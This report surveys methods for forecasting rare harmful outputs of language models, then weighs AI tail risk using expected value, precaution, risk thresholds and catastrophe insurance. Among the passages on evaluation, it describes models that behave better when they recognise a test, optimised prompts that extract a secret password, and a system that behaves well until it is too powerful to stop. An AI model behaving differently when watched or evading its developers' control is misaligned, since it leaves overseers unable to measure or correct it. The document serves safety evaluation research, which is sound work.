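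The forecast is sensitive to the slope, which depends on only ten queries. Suppose the one-in-1,000 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. The one-in-100,000 query would then have an elicitation probability of 25% with a slope of -2, but only 1.3% with a slope of -4. The difference matters less over a much longer range, because the forecast probability eventually approaches 100% with either slope. For the one-in-ten-billion query, the two slopes give 99.6% and 78%. The method therefore assumes that a large enough deployment will include a query that nearly always produces the behaviour. This may be false if the model is unable to produce the behaviour at all.

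### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, they had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries. They measured the probability that each of two Claude models, and their base versions, would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

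They compared the method with a simpler one, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
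| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of about 50, and the normal distribution's by about 250. The line's mistakes were also safer, because it underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the line's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 but hardly changed the normal distribution's.

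The average error of 50-fold, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, combines good forecasts with very bad ones. The line came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method doesn't provide a margin of error that would help a developer tell in advance which kind of forecast it had.

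The chance of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure, because a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write at least 100 full replies to each query and checked each one for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest chance that any one query would produce the term were off by 17 percentage points on average. Three quarters of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted whether that chance would exceed 50%.

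The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and the normal distribution's by 12. But the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively where no instructions in the test had pushed the model above a 50% chance of the behaviour, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

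These results are good evidence that near misses contain information about failures that testers have not yet seen. They are weaker evidence about real deployments, because the simulated deployments of single queries were at most 900 times as large as the tests, while going from 1,000 tests to ten billion uses is a ten-million-fold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they couldn't check, because doing so would have required billions of queries.

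### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, worked out where the errors come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment:

forecast - highest score = noise + curvature - missing kinds + remainder

The forecasts are noisy because the test queries are a random sample. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the one-in-1,000 score, but by chance it might be the one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score. With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, this noise makes forecasts somewhat too high on average. In the worked example, it would typically turn a true figure of 64% into a forecast of about 74%.

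A straight-line forecast is too high if the scores rise more and more slowly among rarer queries, and too low if they rise faster and faster. This error is small for some distributions but as large as the noise for others.

The most dangerous error comes from kinds of query that are missing from the test. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a password to keep secret. Most of their prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but 0.32% contained text that an algorithm had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the milder attempts, and fitting it more carefully would not help.

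Forecasts for real prompts were often too low, perhaps because of the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

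Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and the results don't show that forecasts are always too low. In a separate study of WildChat with 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five other measures. One of the four was nearly the same measure of offensive first words, for the smallest Qwen3 model, and its average forecast was too low when the test had 1,000 prompts. A developer therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

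### Training a model to fail predictably

If common queries reveal nothing about rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model further until its worst failures lie close to the line used to forecast them. At each step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

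A model could also become more predictable by becoming less safe. When the researchers trained without a safeguard and used the same split of prompts throughout, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of revealing a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk score.

In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The typical error fell from a factor of nearly 60 to a factor of less than 2, and the model also became far less likely to reveal the password. Ordinary safety training, which lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In a simulated maze with traps, however, the new method did only about as well as ordinary training. It did twice as well once the researchers applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts.

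Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempt greatly improved the forecasts, but in the three of four model sizes the researchers checked, the models could no longer give usable replies to ordinary questions and mostly produced strings of asterisks. The training had penalised changes to the wrong part of the reply. A gentler version kept 79 of 80 ordinary replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of toxic prompts.

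The failed attempt illustrates a general weakness of training a model on the same score that testers use to judge it. For example, the model might learn to put a password later in its reply, where a score based on the first word would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 from the original model. The method is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it works on the most capable models. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

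### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling estimates the chance of a rare failure without extrapolating. Testers choose inputs that are more likely to cause the failure, then give each failure less weight to correct for that choice. Suppose one query in ten million makes a model fail, and testers change the mix of queries so that those queries are 100,000 times as common. The model will then fail about 10 of every 1,000 tests. Counting each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure gives the correct estimate of one in ten million, from 1,000 tests instead of many millions.

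In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random text would make very small language models choose a particular next word or word fragment, when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate method.

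But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure. If a model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a secret 20-digit code, testers could search forever without seeing a failure, and they would estimate its probability as zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. It also points out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which testers of a real system wouldn't have.

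Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the chance of a failure from the model's internal workings, without needing an example of one. They recorded the model's internal state on about 65,000 inputs, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gave about 4.3 billion artificial states, enough to include very rare ones. The method was less accurate than importance sampling because it assumes the two parts are independent. But it could in principle detect a danger whose trigger nobody can find.

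Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on which mistakes matter most. Wu and Hilton's method of combining internal states tends to overestimate rare events, so it can do well when underestimates are much worse than overestimates. When both mistakes are equally bad, Parulekar and Liu's own method was more accurate on two of the three models and about equal on the third. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

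Importance sampling can also reduce the number of answers needed for extrapolation. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal state to create an unsafe version of it, then reweight that version's answers to estimate how often the original would give a harmful one. They can estimate an elicitation probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a query's wording could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude, so testers who try only one wording can badly misjudge a request.

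Outsiders usually can't adjust the internal state of a company's model, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. The researchers approach a rare behaviour in stages, keeping the prompts that come closest to it and generating similar ones. If each stage kept the top tenth, four stages would reach behaviour that one prompt in 10,000 produces. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long replies. But they generate their prompts from random numbers, and warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

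Extrapolation still has one advantage over importance sampling and searching in stages, because testers don't have to cause the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately producing many severe failures could be dangerous, even in a test. This matters little when the failure is offensive words, but a great deal when testing an agent with access to real computers.

### When real use differs from the tests

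Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical overall and still have very different worst cases. Suppose that, on average, two in every ten billion real queries belong to a dangerous kind that never appears in the tests. Almost no comparison of the two sources would reveal the difference, but ten billion real queries would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous kind.

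Forecasts become less accurate as the test prompts differ more from those the model will face. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model on only the mildest attempts to extract the password and forecast its response to the others, the typical error grew from nearly 60-fold to about 5,000-fold. Their training reduced this error too, but only because they could train on examples of the harsher attempts. Attackers look for prompts that the testers missed, and once an attacker publishes one that works, a one-in-100-million event can quickly become common.

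Developers can narrow the gap by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model write the next reply in past conversations, with identifying details removed. This gave informative estimates of how often the model would misbehave after release. The method also worked with public collections of conversations, so outside researchers could use it. But Eshra and colleagues point out that it becomes imprecise for very rare events. Replaying 100,000 conversations would have only a 0.1% chance of including a prompt that occurs once in 100 million.

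Developers could use replayed conversations as the test queries for an extrapolation, and so estimate failures too rare to appear in the test from realistic prompts. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. If the highest elicitation probability rose faster than forecast, a company could restrict the model before the first serious failure.

### Models that recognise tests

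A forecast will be too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a query would produce dangerous behaviour half the time in real use, but the model recognises the test 99% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers would measure an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 50%. More samples would make them more confident in the wrong figure, and extrapolation and importance sampling would both rely on it.

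This is a practical concern because, according to Carroll, most evaluations are "generally recognizable as tests". The rate at which models seemed aware of being evaluated was much closer to the real-use rate in OpenAI's simulations than in traditional evaluations. That removes one reason to distrust the simulation results, though a similar rate doesn't prove that a model behaves the same way in simulations as in real use.

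Wu and Hilton suggest a check for a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like training. Testers would define a range of inputs wide enough to include, even if rarely, anything the model might meet in real use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that range. The method would have to be accurate for extremely small probabilities, and it would probably have to work without any known input that triggers the behaviour. Methods that use a model's internal workings might eventually do both, but so far researchers have tried them only on tiny models and single-word outputs.

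### From one answer to harm in the world

Nearly all these experiments measure a single word, sentence or reply. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long chains of text or actions in the outside world, where risk can also accumulate from step to step. For an agent, the elicitation probability would be the chance that it takes a harmful action at any point during a task.

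Measuring that would take enormous effort. Jones and colleagues' experiment with full replies used at least 100 replies for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all. A million hour-long runs by an agent would take 114 years of running time, and someone would have to simulate the agent's surroundings convincingly. Importance sampling also becomes less reliable over long runs. If an unsafe version of a model is just 1% more likely than the original to choose each of 1,000 words, it is about 21,000 times as likely to write the whole text. The weights can then vary so much that a few unusual runs determine the estimate.

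Even a perfect forecast of bad outputs would be only one part of a risk model. Jones and colleagues checked whether a reply contained certain information, not whether anyone could use it to hurt people. The risk model would also need separate estimates of the chance that a reply leads to an attack and the damage the attack would do.

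## How to decide when the tail is poorly known

People who accept the same probabilities can still make different choices about tail risk, so better forecasts would not end the argument. Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow an AI system that would almost certainly save five million lives over ten years by speeding up medical research, but might also cause human extinction. Its advisers agree that there is a 90% probability that the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000,000 and a 10% probability that it is 1 in 1,000, which averages to about 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that means about 800,000 expected deaths.

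| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives on average, counting only people alive today | Allow | Five million lives outweigh 800,000 expected deaths |
| The same, but count extinction as 100 times as bad as those deaths | Refuse | The expected loss is equivalent to 80 million deaths |
| Ignore any chance below 1 in 1,000 | Allow | 1 in 10,000 is below the cut-off |
| Never risk the ruin of humanity | Refuse | The system might cause extinction |
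| Keep the chance of extinction below 1 in 100,000 | Refuse for now | The average estimate is ten times too high |
| Require insurance against the worst case | Refuse | Nobody can insure against extinction |

### Weighing growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones applies expected value to a similar choice. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, so society should never start running it.

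As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption. At a 1% yearly risk, they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on r, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem. If r is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times as rich but carries a 33% chance of extinction overall. If r is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

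Jones's second model treats extinction as a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (r) | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When r is 2, even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction, assuming living standards would otherwise stay the same. This is because a year of life is worth 6 on Jones's scale at today's consumption, and can't be worth more than 7 however much people consume. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of the gain from 6 to 7 anyway, after discounting, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* likewise finds that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high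 risks.

Longer lives don't lose their value in this way. In the middle column, AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people should then accept a risk of more than one in four. With infinite consumption and r at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

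Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration. His models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set lower limits on acceptable risk. The models are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for choosing a limit. In them, whether AI would extend lives matters more than how fast it would make people richer.

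### How much to spend on reducing the risk

American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. This "value of a statistical life" comes from how people treat small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to a 1% risk of death from AI:

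1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

That is more than a year of American output per person, which is about $85,000. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, but spending may not be able to remove all of it. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk after ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today.

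Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

Small differences in the estimated risk can therefore greatly change how much spending is justified. With Jones's other main assumptions, a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of output, but a risk below about 0.24% justifies spending nothing. This sharp change depends on how he models safety work. In his model, spending 1% of output for ten years, about $300 billion a year in the United States, removes only about 7% of the removable risk, and the first few billion dollars reduce risk hardly more per dollar than the rest. If some early precautions were cheap and effective, they would be worth buying at a much lower level of risk.

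Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments should rely on this analysis rather than on the value of the far future, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Maximizing expected value leads to strange choices when a tiny chance is attached to an enormous outcome. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom later wrote a well-known version. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is still 1,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. If you think the chance is even lower, he can make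 up for it by promising to save more lives.

One answer is that larger promises are harder to believe. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. That may be a good reason to keep the wallet, but it doesn't show that probabilities always fall fast enough to cancel larger stakes.

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny chance of something good enough always beats a modest benefit that is certain. Jones's second model becomes fanatical when r is 1 or less, because a chance of infinite consumption then justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this unappealing.

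Ignoring very small chances is a simple way to avoid fanaticism, but the result depends on how people describe a risk. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men ignore. A 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction is above this cut-off, but if it comes from ten separate dangers of 1 in 50,000 each, someone who looks at them one at a time will ignore them all. Similarly, if 1,000 companies each took an independent 1 in 11,000 risk of causing extinction, every company could ignore its own risk, yet the overall chance would be about 9%.

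Rejecting fanaticism altogether is also difficult. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a series of trades. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain. Someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 10,000 instead, then a 98% chance of saving 100,000, and so on. Each trade lowers the chance by a hundredth of its current value and multiplies the number of people you could save by ten. Every trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them you have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of saving anyone.

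Someone who wants to avoid that result has to either refuse a trade at some point, turning down a prize ten times as large because it is very slightly less likely, or say that each step is an improvement but the last option is worse than the first. An upper limit on how good an outcome can be, as in Jones's models when r is above 1, also means refusing a trade at some point. All of these positions are uncomfortable, so the oddity of fanaticism doesn't by itself prove that expected value is wrong.

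The dispute matters less for AI if the published forecasts are roughly right. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, which are 200 and 1,000 times Buffon's cut-off. The dispute still matters when one person is deciding whether to help. A donor whose money lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion saves 0.8 lives on average, but will almost certainly make no difference. The case for action by a government that could lower it by 1 in 1,000 doesn't depend on such tiny chances.

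### Never risk ruin

Some people reject expected value because an average can be high even when ruin is nearly certain. Suppose a gambler keeps betting everything on a game with a 60% chance of tripling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each round increases the gambler's money by 80% on average. After 20 rounds, the average is about 127,000 times the original stake, but the chance of having anything left is about 1 in 27,000.

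Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) apply this reasoning to technology in *The Precautionary Principle*. They argue that nobody should repeatedly take even a small risk of ruin, because the risks add up until ruin is almost certain. If companies released 100 AI systems a year, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, the chance of extinction within a century would be 63%. Anyone who wants to take such a risk should therefore have to show that the technology is safe, and a lack of evidence of harm isn't enough.

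Taleb and his colleagues apply this rule only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm, which in their view usually includes accidents at nuclear power stations. But it isn't always obvious which group a danger belongs in. Taleb and his colleagues apply the rule to genetically modified crops, whereas Weitzman thought natural selection offered some reassurance about these crops.

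The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can rule out every option, because refusing a technology is also risky. In the government's case, waiting a year would lead to 500,000 deaths if the system turned out to be safe enough to allow. It might still be worth waiting for better information. Suppose a test could show whether the chance of extinction is 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. The government would refuse the system in the second case, where the expected number of deaths is 8 million. Averaged over both possible results, this would save 300,000 lives. There is a 90% chance that the government would allow the system after the test, so each year of waiting would lead to 450,000 deaths on average. The test is therefore worth a delay of up to eight months.

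Delay can even increase the risk of ruin. Suppose humanity faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year from other causes, such as pandemics, and the new system would reduce it by a fifth. Each year without the system would then add 1 in 5,000 to the chance of extinction, twice the 1 in 10,000 risk of allowing it. If the choice were between allowing the system now and allowing it next year, someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would have to allow it now.

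Economists have reached different conclusions about timing. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a powerful technology whose harms are irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that speeding up growth may be best if it gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. The ruin argument is a good reason to count repeated risks together and to demand strong evidence before taking an irreversible one, but it can't settle a case where both choices carry a risk of ruin.

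### Setting a limit on risk

Regulators in other industries often set risk limits above zero. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how AI developers could set such limits. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits danger directly,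 but checking it requires estimates that are still very unreliable.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend setting a risk threshold first, using a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and then relying mainly on tests of those capabilities. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a major biological attack. Suppose also that terrorists make ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. A model that doubled that chance for every attempt would add the permitted 1 in 1,000, so the capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model would double it. If safeguards kept nine of the ten attempts from getting any help, the developer could release a model that made the remaining one up to eleven times as likely to succeed.

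Whoever chooses the limit must still judge how much benefit justifies how much harm, and how much companies should have to spend on safety. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make that judgement. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has already taken is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk threshold decide a case on its own.

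A regulator that sets a limit also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. In the government's case, the most likely estimate of the chance of extinction is 1 in a million, well within a limit of 1 in 100,000. The average estimate is ten times the limit, and the pessimistic one is 100 times the limit. A company could pass or fail depending on which estimate the regulator used.

Most companies have not set limits this precise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk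 it would tolerate. Many policies used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, not how safely they behaved, and a company could follow a vague policy carefully. But outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to a limit it never stated.

Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies use different baselines. If the baseline includes rivals' models, risk can grow without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose each company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After ten such releases, the total risk could be 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

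California law and the European Union's AI Act largely leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague policy is harder to violate. Developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to estimate and model severe risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods.

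### Why heavy tails defeat diversification

Insurance could give companies a financial reason to limit risk, since an insurer can charge more for a dangerous system or refuse to cover it. Insurers normally manage large losses by spreading them. If 100 companies share their losses equally, each pays a hundredth of every loss.

This stops working when the tail is heavy enough. For a member's share of one loss to exceed some very large amount x, that loss has to exceed 100x. Under a power law with tail index a, this is 100^a times as rare as a loss above x. But there are now 100 companies that could suffer it. Far out in the tail, sharing among n companies therefore multiplies each member's chance of paying more than x by:

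n / n^a = n^(1-a)

| Tail index | Chance of a very large loss for each of 100 members, compared with no sharing |
|---|---|
| 2 | A hundredth |
| 1.1 | 0.63 times |
| 1 | About the same |
| 0.74 | 3.3 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove a stronger result for independent losses with a tail index of 1 or below. Sharing these losses makes each member's loss more likely to exceed any given level, not just very large ones. They also show that this can't happen if the average loss is finite. Henderson and colleagues found the index of 0.74 in the table for the number of organisations hit by a cyber event, so the problem could arise in practice with AI agents.

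Real losses have a ceiling, and an insurer can lower its own by capping what it pays for each claim. Sharing risks can then work if enough insurers take part, but a small group may still be worse off than if each kept its own risks. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show that insurers may therefore refuse to cover catastrophes even though the market as a whole is large enough to share them. A central agency could help by getting enough insurers to join at once.

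### Proposals for insuring AI catastrophes

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI disasters that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. For comparison, they put American losses from the 11 September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion. After those attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted building projects and grounded airliners until the government stepped in. Some of the people behind these proposals work for insurers, including one that specialises in AI, and stand to gain from a larger market, but they don't claim that private insurance can cover the worst cases.

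Their first proposal is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the leading AI developers would own together. Diversification is a weak argument for it. If five developers with independent losses and a tail index of 0.74 shared their losses without a limit, each would become about 1.5 times as likely to face a loss above a given very large size. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) similarly finds that companies facing such losses have no reason to share them.

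A mutual could still make AI safer, because each member would have to help pay for the others' mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. Their mutual charged lower premiums to operators that did well. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents then fell sharply, though stricter regulation after the accident could also explain part of the fall. AI developers would have to let rivals inspect their work, which may be harder than it is for electricity companies that serve different regions.

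Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from other investors. An insurer sells a bond that pays high interest, and investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The price would also indicate how likely investors think the disaster is. If they accepted an extra 6% a year on a bond that the disaster would wipe out, they presumably thought its chance was below 6% a year. But investors know much less than developers about how dangerous a model is, so the price could be badly wrong. These bonds are also expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

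Governments would cover the largest losses, since they usually end up paying for disasters anyway. The United States already divides the cost of a nuclear accident this way. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government could demand premiums and stronger security in return for promising to cover the largest losses. Without such conditions, developers might take more risks because taxpayers would bear the worst losses. Some evidence suggests that the American terrorism insurance programme, which works as a subsidy, has had this effect.

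No insurer or government could compensate anyone after human extinction, so an insurance premium can't reflect the full cost of extinction. Insurance could reduce that risk only indirectly, if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion accident also make extinction less likely. Better passwords and closer monitoring might reduce both risks when an agent escapes its developer's control. They would help less against a system that behaved well until it was too powerful to stop, because such a system would cause no smaller accidents for insurers to learn from.
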